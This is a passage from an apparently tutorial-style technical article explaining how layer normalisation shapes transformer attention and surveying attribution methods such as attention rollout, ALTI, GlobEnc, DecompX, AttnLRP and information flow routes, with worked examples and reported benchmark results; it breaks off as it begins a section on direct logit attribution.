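Geometrically, layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, which removes a vector's component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1). It then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the remainder a length of √d. For example, (3, 3, −1, −1) becomes (2, 2, −2, −2) and then (1, 1, −1, −1), which has length √4 = 2. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) call these steps projection and scaling, and argue that each helps the attention layer that follows.

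Projection makes it easy to attend to all tokens equally. After projection, every vector that enters the key matrix is at right angles to the uniform vector. If the head maps its query back into the same space and gets a multiple of the uniform vector, every score is zero and all the weights are equal, whatever the tokens are. (Brody and colleagues leave out the gain and bias, but these don't spoil the effect. With nonzero gains, a query vector of (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d) gives every token the same score.)

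They tested this on a task where equal attention is useful: finding the most common symbol in a sequence of 50, with 20 possible symbols. The model had one layer, one head and vectors of eight numbers. With projection, its queries turned towards the uniform vector during training. Without projection, it also learned the task but needed three times as many steps. Projection seems to make equal attention easier to learn, though it isn't necessary, since a query matrix of zeros would have the same effect.

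Scaling ensures that any token can get the highest score. Suppose that, without scaling, three tokens have the key vectors (2, −2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The third is the average of the other two, so its score is always the average of their scores, and no query can make it the highest. Brody and colleagues call such a key unselectable. Any key inside the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages) is also unselectable.

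Normalisation changes the first two vectors to (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) and leaves the third as it is. The query vector (1, −1, 1, −1) now gives scores of 2.83, 2.83 and 4, so the third token gets the highest score. In any set of distinct vectors of equal length, a query equal to one of them gives that vector the highest score, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other vector of that length.

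To measure how often keys are unselectable, Brody and colleagues trained two four-layer language models on Wikipedia, again with vectors of only eight numbers, and ran them on passages from a question-answering dataset. One model had the scaling step and the other did not. The table gives the percentage of unselectable keys in each layer:

| Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
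| Model without scaling | 51.0 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Normal model, before normalisation | 44.8 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 26.1 |
| Normal model, after normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model without scaling also had a higher loss. In film reviews, its unselectable words included "talent", "fun" and "offensive", which a sentiment classifier would presumably need.

These effects are probably much weaker in large models, as Brody and colleagues acknowledge. With hundreds of dimensions, a vector rarely falls inside the convex hull of the others, and a model has many other ways to spread its attention evenly. The guarantee that any key can be selected is also weaker for narrow heads, because it assumes that a head can produce any query vector in the full space. A head of width 64 in a 768-dimensional model can only produce queries in a 64-dimensional subspace, so it may be unable to select some keys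 that are selectable in principle.

RMSNorm keeps the scaling and drops the projection, so all keys remain selectable but the uniform vector loses its special role. This may make little difference in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the hidden vectors of language models trained with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm had on average no component along the uniform vector, so removing that component is redundant once a model is trained. The models need not have learned this, since a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction.

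### How normalisation can favour recent tokens

Removing a vector's length can also change which positions get the most attention. In a left-to-right model, stacked attention layers on their own favour earlier tokens. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding layer normalisation produces a bias towards later tokens.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the tokens' starting vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, that the first layer averages evenly over all tokens so far, and that there is no residual connection. Position i then holds the average of the first i tokens. If the second layer scores positions by a plain dot product, position i gives every position j up to i the same score, 1/i times the squared length of a starting vector. But an average of more tokens is shorter, in proportion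 to 1/√j, and normalisation removes this difference. The scores become proportional to

√(j / i)

From position 4, the relative scores of positions 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 and 1, so the most recent position scores highest.

According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Kim and colleagues' result also holds with residual connections, but it concerns the order of attention scores in the second layer. It doesn't establish which tokens most influence the output after many layers.

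### One divisor for all contributions

Recall that all the parts of a normalised sum share one divisor. In the example, the sum at C consists of C's own vector and A's contribution, and the divisor is 1.09. Now let a third component, such as a feed-forward layer, add (3, 3, −3, −3) before the normalisation. The standard deviation rises to 3.19, and the shares change as follows:

| Component | Vector | Share without the third component | Share with it |
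|---|---|---|---|
| C's own vector | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.92, −0.92, 0.92, −0.92) | (0.31, −0.31, 0.31, −0.31) |
| A, through attention | (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.073, −0.073, 0.092, −0.092) | (0.025, −0.025, 0.031, −0.031) |
| Third component | (3, 3, −3, −3) | none | (0.94, 0.94, −0.94, −0.94) |

The first two shares shrink by a factor of 2.9. The attention weights and transformed values in the block haven't changed, so an attention map and the lengths αf(x) would look the same as before. The third component is at right angles to the rest of the sum, so it doesn't cancel any of it and reduces the other shares only by increasing the divisor.

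A component can also increase the contributions of the others. If the third component added (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) instead, it would cancel half of C's own vector, the standard deviation would fall to 0.59, and A's share would grow by a factor of 1.8.

The shares divide a fixed total, much as attention weights do. With a gain of 1 and no bias, the normalised vector always has length √d. Projecting each share onto the direction of that vector and dividing by √d gives values that sum to 1, although unlike attention weights they can be negative. Without the third component, C's own vector accounts for 91.7 per cent and A for 8.3 per cent. With (3, 3, −3, −3) added, the third component accounts for 88.3 per cent, C's own vector for 10.7 per cent and A for 1.0 per cent. A's percentage falls more than the length of its share does because the added component also changes the direction of the output.

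As in the first toy case, a component's share differs from the effect of removing it. A's share without the third component has a length of 0.166, but removing A changes the output only from (0.991, −0.991, 1.009, −1.009) to (1, −1, 1, −1), a difference of length 0.018. The share is nine times as long because most of A's contribution lies along C's own vector, and normalisation compensates for its loss. The size of such errors in trained models depends on the directions in which components write, so it has to be measured.

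### What the gain does to the mixing ratio

Layer normalisation can change the mixing ratio by subtracting the mean or by applying a gain that varies across dimensions. The shared divisor and a uniform gain cannot change it, because they scale all contributions equally.

The two-token example from the beginning shows both effects. At position B, token A contributed (0, 0.8, 0, −0.8), while the residual vector and B's contribution through the head together made (3, 2.2, −1, −0.2). Before normalisation, the mixing ratio is 22.7 per cent. Subtracting the mean leaves A's contribution alone but shortens what B keeps of itself, which raises the ratio to 25.5 per cent. An unequal gain then has a larger effect:

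| Gain | Contribution of A | What B keeps of itself | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0.4, 0, −0.4) | (1, 0.6, −1, −0.6) | 25.5% |
| (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2) | (0, 0.8, 0, −0.8) | (0.5, 1.2, −0.5, −1.2) | 38.1% |
| (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2) | (2, 0.3, −2, −0.3) | 9.0% |

The ratio varies so much because A writes only to the second and fourth dimensions, while much of what B keeps is in the other two. In the example with position C, A's contribution and C's own vector have nearly the same shape, so the ratio stays between 7.4 and 9.1 per cent for any choice of gain.

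The small drop Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT when they included normalisation must therefore come from the gain and the subtraction of the mean. BERT's gains apparently tend to favour dimensions in which a token's own vector is relatively large.

### A task that uniform attention can solve

Normalisation can make attention weights a worse guide to what each token contributes, and can also make them almost irrelevant to how a model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove the latter in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, for a task that seems to require a very specific attention pattern.

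The task is to continue a sequence of several types of brackets so that they match. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The set of valid sequences is called a Dyck language, and here the brackets can nest only to a limited depth. At any point, at most one closing bracket is correct, the one that matches the last bracket still open. A conventional program would keep the open brackets in a stack, so one might expect an attention head to attend to the last open bracket. Earlier studies had found such attention patterns.

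Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. They assume that the first layer's output for each bracket is a vector e that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer takes a weighted sum of values, normalises it, adds the residual vector, and passes the result to a feed-forward network.

The central requirement is that a matched pair of brackets should have no effect on what comes next. The pair's two contributions to the weighted sum must therefore cancel, whichever bracket is attending to them. This is possible only if the difference between their scores is always the same, which gives the balance condition:

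(e₁ − e₂) W_Q W_Kᵀ (e_open − e_close)ᵀ = 0

Here e_open and e_close belong to any matching pair, and e₁ and e₂ to any two closing brackets that leave something open. Suppose the opening and closing brackets of a pair have exponentiated scores of 4 and 1 from one position, and 40 and 10 from another. If the closing bracket's value is −4 times the opening bracket's, their contributions cancel in both cases. The condition fixes the ratio of the weights within a pair but not the pair's total attention, so an attention map could highlight a pair that contributes nothing.

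Wen and colleagues prove that a model must meet the condition to predict optimally at every length, provided that normalisation doesn't reduce any bracket's value to zero. They also prove that the condition is sufficient with suitable first-layer vectors, values and feed-forward network.

The proof of necessity resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool from the theory of formal languages. Take any sequence that ends with a closing bracket and still has an open one, and insert n copies of a matched pair. The correct continuation stays the same. Before the softmax divides by its total, the weighted sum at the last position is v + nu, where v comes from the original brackets and u from one inserted pair. Dividing by the softmax total only changes the length of this vector, so normalisation cancels that step and the result (after subtracting the mean) is

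(v + nu) / ‖v + nu‖

If u is not zero, this approaches u / ‖u‖ as n grows, and the information in v about which bracket is still open disappears. Without that information, the model can't choose the right bracket to close, so u must be zero.

When u is zero, normalisation rescales the sum to the unit vector v / ‖v‖, however many pairs there are. Without normalisation, the useful part of the sum would shrink towards zero, because the softmax total grows with every inserted pair. With uniform attention and 1,000 matched pairs, for example, the last open bracket gets a weight of about 1/2,000.

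Yang and colleagues describe the same effect in more general terms. If every position-wise operation in a transformer can enlarge differences only up to a fixed factor, and its position encodings are bounded, then changing one of n tokens changes an output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. This bound can fail if layer normalisation omits the tiny constant under its square root, because there is then no fixed limit on how much it can enlarge a small difference. Wen and colleagues omit the constant, but in a real model it would matter only for very long sequences.

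The position of the residual connection also matters. Wen and colleagues normalise the attention output alone, then add the residual vector. If a model instead adds the residual vector before normalising, as in a post-norm block, the balance condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The attention output then shrinks relative to a residual vector of constant length, and normalising the sum doesn't restore its relative size.

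Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition, because all the scores are equal. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no position encoding can generate the language at any length. It needs only a causal mask and a special starting token.

The first layer in this construction computes the depth of the current bracket. Its value matrix gives +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, and records the starting token in a separate dimension. The average over all tokens so far is (1, 1)/2 for "(" and (2, 1)/3 for "((", leaving out the dimensions that are zero. Normalisation removes the divisors, and the direction of the resulting vector gives the depth. Without the starting token, "(" and "((" would have the same average. The second layer uses values that cancel within matched pairs, so only brackets that are still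 open contribute to the sum.

An attention map of this model would show every token attending equally to everything before it, and would not reveal the brackets' structure. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

### Which patterns does training produce?

The proof shows that unhelpful attention patterns can work, so Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They trained two-layer models on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns didn't look like a stack.

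To measure the variation between models, Wen and colleagues trained each kind from 40 random initialisations and compared the attention patterns on the same 16 brackets. For any two patterns, they added up the squared differences between corresponding weights. The averages were:

| Attention patterns | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard model with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard model without position encoding | 2.27 |
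| Model with a constrained first layer | 0.24 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |

Two standard models that solve the task almost equally well have attention patterns that differ nearly as much as random ones. In the constrained models, the first layer outputs only type and depth, as in the theorem. Their attention patterns vary much less between initialisations, although changing the learning rate or how the first layer encodes type and depth still led to clearly different patterns. Most of the variation in the standard models probably depends on what the first layer learns to output.

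Attention patterns can differ by more than the 2.85 for random patterns. Random weights are usually spread over many tokens, so two random rows don't differ much, whereas two rows that each put all their weight on a different token differ by 2. On another set of sequences, the average difference for standard models was 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without. Some of these models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start.

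The balance condition was more informative than the attention patterns. For models trained on sequences of limited length N, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which the effect of a matched pair must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. They tested models with a constrained first layer on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and those closer to satisfying the condition generally did better. Penalising models during training when their predictions changed because matched brackets came first improved both balance and accuracy. When the training data also included unfinished sequences, balance no longer predicted accuracy on long inputs, but the penalty still helped.

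Attention patterns that look meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and its attention head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Attending to brackets doesn't help with copying, which the model can do through the residual connection.

Wen and colleagues say that readable attention patterns can emerge but may be infrequent, and that their proofs concern which solutions exist, not which ones training tends to produce. They object to methods that examine a single component, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix, and infer from it what the whole model does. They see no conflict with work that traces how the components of one particular model act together.

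## Can influence be traced back to the input through many layers?

An attention map, a mixing ratio and a split over a normalisation each describe a single layer. From the second layer on, the vector at a position contains information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.8 on that position cannot be read as a weight of 0.8 on the original token. To find out which input tokens influenced a prediction, one has to combine the results across layers.

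### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this with nothing but attention weights. Attention rollout works as follows:

1. Average the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix W per layer.
2. Mix W with the identity matrix, A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, so that the residual connection counts for exactly as much as attention.
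3. Multiply these matrices from the last layer down to the first.
4. Take the row for the position that makes the prediction. Its entries sum to 1 and are the scores of the input tokens.

Multiplying the matrices gives each token a score equal to the total weight of all the paths that lead to it. A path goes through one position in each layer, and its weight is the product of the entries of A along the way.

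In the two-head example, the averaged weights at position C were 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C, so step 2 gives the row (0.225, 0.225, 0.55). If the model reads from left to right, A attends only to itself, and its row is (1, 0, 0). If B gives equal weight to A and itself, its row is (0.25, 0.75, 0). With two such layers, rollout at position C gives scores of 0.41 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.30 for C. B gets this score even though its two contributions to C cancelled completely in the two-head example.

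Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the predicting position. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that use the same pipe share its capacity. In the example, 0.225 can reach A by each of three paths, for a total of 0.675. B scores 0.45 and C 0.55. The scores don't sum to 1 because the method computes each token's maximum flow separately. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

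Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, such as the one after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, in the same order. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

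Neither model had a causal mask. In a left-to-right model, information moves only forwards, so both methods favour the first tokens. If the example's layer is repeated twelve times, rollout gives A 96 per cent of the score at C. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

### How the equal split compounds

In the standard BERT, the measured mixing ratio averaged 18.8 per cent, whereas an equal split implies 48.6 per cent. That is a factor of 2.6 in one layer, but rollout multiplies twelve of them. At the measured ratio, the path that never leaves its own position keeps 0.812¹² of its weight, the 8 per cent we calculated earlier. With the equal split it keeps far less:

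0.514¹² ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03 per cent

These numbers only illustrate the scale of the error. They don't measure a quantity that is conserved from layer to layer, because the ratio compares vector lengths, and the length of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their lengths.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this assumption in *GlobEnc*. They trained BERT on three classification tasks (sentiment, inference between sentences, and hate speech) and compared rollout scores at [CLS] with gradient times input. With the equal split, the rank correlations were −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13. When they kept the averaged attention weights but gave each position its measured mixing ratio, the correlations rose to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.53.

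Rollout may have done better on the verb task partly because that model was small, with vectors of only 128 numbers. Small models tend to have higher mixing ratios, so assuming an equal split is a smaller error.

### Distance to the output instead of length

The obvious repair is to replace the attention weights with lengths of contributions before multiplying. But lengths ignore direction, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate them. ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead scores a contribution by how close it comes to the output of the attention block. If y is that output and tⱼ is what token j contributes to it, including the residual connection and the normalisation,

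pⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁), cⱼ = pⱼ / Σₖ pₖ

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of these shares across layers. It adds no identity matrix, because tⱼ already includes the residual vector at its actual size.

At position C, leaving out the normalisation, y is (1.08, −1.08, 1.1, −1.1) and ‖y‖₁ is 4.36. C's own vector is at a distance of 0.36 from y, so its p is 4. A's contribution is at a distance of 4, so its p is 0.36, and B contributes nothing. The shares are 91.7 per cent for C, 8.3 per cent for A and 0 per cent for B, the same as when they are calculated from vector lengths. If A's vector pointed the opposite way, its length would stay the same, but its ALTI share would be zero. ALTI shares are never negative, so they don't distinguish a token that works against the output from one that has no effect.

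To test the scores, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scored 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the prediction depended more on the removed tokens. The table gives the average fall for BERT. Integrated gradients, the strongest of the gradient methods on average, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral input to the real one.

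| Method | Single-sentence reviews | Yelp reviews | Full film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

When only the highest-scored tokens were kept instead, ALTI preserved the prediction best, with one tie. Its rankings also agreed more closely than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in random seed.

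Most of ALTI's gain over rollout with lengths comes from taking direction into account, and only a little from the choice of distance. On the single-sentence reviews, rollout scored 0.134 with lengths and 0.300 with ordinary Euclidean distances, while ALTI, which uses the sum of absolute differences, scored 0.317.

### Why one normalisation can be worse than none

GlobEnc keeps lengths and extends them to the end of the block. Besides the attention heads, the first residual connection and the first normalisation, it includes the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It omits the feed-forward output itself, which affects the result only through the divisor of the second normalisation. The table shows what each addition does to the rank correlation with gradient times input:

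| Components included | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Heads, with the residual at an equal share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Heads and actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first normalisation alone destroys the correlation. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have extreme gains in the same dimensions but in opposite directions, so the second shrinks the dimensions that the first stretches. In the two-token example, a gain of (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2) raised the mixing ratio from 25.5 to 38.1 per cent. A second normalisation with a gain of (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5) would return it to 25.5 per cent. An analysis that leaves out the second normalisation therefore includes a distortion that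 does not reach the next layer.

Combining layers through rollout also raised the correlation of GlobEnc's scores on the sentiment task, from 0.41 for the last layer alone to 0.77.

But a method can agree closely with gradients and still perform worse than they do. In the removal test above, GlobEnc did worse than integrated gradients on three of the four tasks. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference. The stretched dimensions may affect distances to the output less than they affect lengths.

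### Feed-forward layers change the map too

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, but the vector at that position already mixes contributions from several tokens, and the layer can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's. Splitting the layer's output among tokens is difficult because the activation function g between its two matrices is nonlinear, so applying g to a sum is not the same as applying g to each term and adding the results.

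Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solve this with integrated gradients, applied only to the activation function. Suppose that token j supplies sⱼ of a neuron's total input S. On the line from zero to the actual inputs, the total is tS, with t rising from 0 to 1, and the average slope of g along this line is g(S)/S (given that g(0) = 0). Token j's share of the neuron's output is therefore

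sⱼ g(S) / S

The shares add up to g(S) exactly, but, as with layer normalisation, a part's share need not equal the effect of removing that part. For example, a neuron might output positive totals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If two tokens supply 3 and −2, the output is 1 and the shares are 3 and −2. If they supply 2 and −3, the output and both shares are zero, but removing the second token would raise the output to 2.

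Kobayashi and colleagues computed maps before and after each component in 11 masked language models and two left-to-right models. They measured change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. On average across layers, the feed-forward component changed the map by 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, and normalisation changed it by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The token pairs that the feed-forward layers amplified most included pieces of the same word and words that form a fixed expression. Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain this, since its correlation with the amplification was at most 0.14.

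The rest of the block then undoes much of the change. In most layers, the residual vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and the next normalisation has small gains in the dimensions where that output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 per cent of dimensions with the smallest gains, the feed-forward layers changed the map by less than half as much in BERT (0.09) and hardly at all in GPT-2 (0.02). As with the GlobEnc result, a map taken in the middle of a block can be misleading even if it is calculated correctly.

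### Carrying vectors through all the layers

Rollout multiplies single numbers, a more basic weakness that better shares within each layer don't remove. In the example, A supplies 8.3 per cent of the vector at C, so rollout credits A with 8.3 per cent of whatever a later layer takes from C. But suppose a head in the next layer reads the difference between the third and first numbers of that vector. All of this difference comes from A's contribution (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1), because the first and third numbers of C's own vector (1, −1, 1, −1) are equal.

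DecompX, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoids this by keeping the vectors. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token k, and passes every part through the model separately. In an attention layer, the part from token k becomes

zᵢ,ₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ,ₖ W_Vʰ W_Oʰ

where xⱼ,ₖ is the part of the vector at position j that comes from token k. The residual connection adds xᵢ,ₖ, and layer normalisation splits over the parts as before. For the activation function, DecompX draws a straight line from the origin to the actual output, which gives the slope g(S)/S and hence the same split as integrated gradients, apart from the treatment of biases. It distributes each bias over the tokens according to how strongly their parts align with it. At the end it passes the parts through the classifier. Each token then has a positive or negative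 score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

To compare methods on BERT, Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-scored tokens with [MASK] and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

| Method | Sentiment | Sentence inference | Question inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward layers | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
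| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

On the sentiment task, keeping only the 10 per cent of tokens that DecompX scored highest lowered accuracy by 2.64 points, from 92.89 per cent. The drop was 7.34 points with the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

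Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward layers or the biases, which suggests that part of its lead comes from the signs. A method without signs also gives high ranks to tokens that count against the predicted class. Masking those tokens raises the probability of that class, whereas a good ranking should lower it in this test. In one inference example, the model predicted "entailment", but GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted "or bolted", which mattered for "contradiction". Signs don't explain the whole lead, because carrying vectors still did better than GlobEnc when the classifier, the feed-forward layers and the biases were all left out of DecompX.

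DecompX treats the attention weights from the actual run as fixed, so a token that matters only because it directs attention to other tokens gets no credit for that effect.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a number at the output, such as a logit, and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on. In a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ, input i receives

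Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ xᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of output j. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) An activation function passes its relevance on unchanged. Together these rules divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input supplied, which is the same split as in DecompX. The total stays constant from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes, early implementations for transformers applied such rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks.

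Attention needs additional rules because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to stop the relevance at the softmax and at the normalisation, which amounts to treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let some of the relevance through the weights. For the softmax they use a linear approximation around the actual scores, which gives the score sⱼ a relevance of

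sⱼ (Rⱼ − αⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

where Rⱼ is now the relevance of the weight αⱼ. If Rⱼ is proportional to the weight times the token's readout, the bracket is proportional to αⱼ(rⱼ − L), the softmax term from the one-layer classifier. A score then matters only if its token's readout differs from the average. Softmax turns a row of zeros into equal weights, not zeros, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to a bias. RMSNorm turns zeros into zeros and needs no such bias.

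*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a related method that sends no relevance through the attention weights. Both methods give signed scores for a chosen output, and AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass.

### Routes through a language model

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace the route by which a token's information reaches the output, which a score for each input token doesn't show. They start from the final vector at the last position and use ALTI's formula to score everything that fed into it: the residual connection, the feed-forward layer, and each head's contribution from each token. They keep the connections that score above a threshold, move down to the positions those connections come from, and repeat.

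A drawback of scoring heads separately is that a token can get credit even when its contributions cancel out across heads. In the two-head example, B's contributions at C were (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) through head 1 and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) through head 2. The first has a proximity of 0.2 to the output. The second moves away from the output, so the formula sets its proximity to zero. B ends up with 4.4 per cent of the total, whereas ALTI adds up the heads first and gives it nothing. The separate scores do show that head 1 added something from B, which ALTI's score does not show.

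On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes in GPT-2 consisted largely of heads that earlier work had identified by intervening in the model. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on activation patching. The routes also contained heads that are active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these heads by subtracting the results for similar sentences with three different names.

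The scores measure closeness to the vector in the residual stream and do not use the predicted token, so the route is the same for "Mary" and "John".

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) treats an attention head and a feed-forward layer as the same kind of operation, a weighted sum of values. Attention weights select among positions, while feed-forward activations select among neurons, each of which has a fixed output vector. Holding all these selections at their values from the actual run turns the model into a single linear graph, through which one can trace credit back from the prediction.

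Each component's initial credit is how much it raises the chosen logit relative to the vocabulary average, with the scale frozen. A head divides its credit among the positions it attends to, in proportion to how far each one's weighted value points along the head's target direction. This is the direction of the chosen logit at the output, and the direction of what the attention layer wrote in lower layers. Each position's credit then splits equally among the key, the query and the value, and passes to the earlier components that produced them. A token can therefore get credit for attracting or directing attention, which it cannot in DecompX.

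Signed shares can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 1.01 and −1 sum to 0.01, and dividing by this sum gives shares of 101 and −100. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which reduces the shares to 0.63 and −0.62. In a test on 15 prompts, the method did no better than chance without such a limit, and any limit of 0.2 or more worked about equally well.

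In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's connections in the graph correlated with the damage from cutting them (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers). In GPT-2, the graph also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each one ran through queries, keys or values. But components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when the prompt didn't contain the task, so large credit isn't evidence that a component does anything specific to a task. The method also assumes pre-norm, so it doesn't apply to BERT without modification.

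### The methods on the same test

Chen and colleagues compared four of these methods on GPT-2 small with 300 sentences. They set the input vectors of more and more tokens to zero, once from the highest-scored token down and once from the lowest up, and recorded the probability of the original next token. The area between the two curves is larger if the ranking is better. The table also shows what kind of score each method gives:

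| Method | Signed scores | Depends on the predicted output | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, flow, ALTI, GlobEnc, feed-forward maps | no | no | not tested | not tested |
| DecompX | yes | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Information flow routes | no | no | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | yes | yes | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | yes | yes | 0.049 | 91% |
| Linear graph | yes | yes | 0.085 | 100% |
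| Random order | – | – | −0.001 | 49% |

The gap between the linear graph and information flow routes is too small to rank them. Information flow routes do surprisingly well given that they don't use the predicted token. A method seems to score well on this test if it finds the tokens that the model uses in general, at least on these sentences, which Chen and colleagues chose because GPT-2 predicted a content word with some confidence.

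The result for AttnLRP depends heavily on which output value it explains. Adding a constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the raw logit, and the relevance scores must add up to the value being explained. GPT-2's logits are around −100, and with the raw logit AttnLRP had a positive area on only 6 per cent of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary first gave the 99 per cent in the table.

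The methods differ more clearly on the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 has heads that detect the second "John" and suppress that name as the next word. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the second "John" with a name in the same place in sentences without repetition. AttnLRP gave the unrepeated name 54.5 per cent of the positive credit for predicting itself and −4.3 per cent for predicting a different name. For the repeated name, the credit for predicting itself fell to 2.1 per cent. The linear graph gave 23.9, 8.7 and 7.3 per cent for the same three cases. Information flow routes gave the unrepeated name 7.2 per cent whichever name was the target, so this method didn't distinguish copying a name from using its position. No independent measurement gives the correct credit in these cases, and Chen and colleagues don't treat a larger drop as proof that a method is more accurate.

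## How accurate are head attributions that treat normalisation as fixed?

Several methods in the last section hold the divisor of layer normalisation at its value from the actual run. Direct logit attribution does this in the simplest setting, the step from the final residual stream to the logits. This setting is good for measuring the error introduced by fixing the divisor, because one can calculate the correct answer exactly.

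### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

Let r be the final residual vector at a position, c the vector that one component (a head, say) added to it, and W_U the final matrix that produces the logits. The component's direct effect is the change in the logits when we subtract c and normalise again:

DE(c) = LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U

Direct logit attribution keeps the old divisor:

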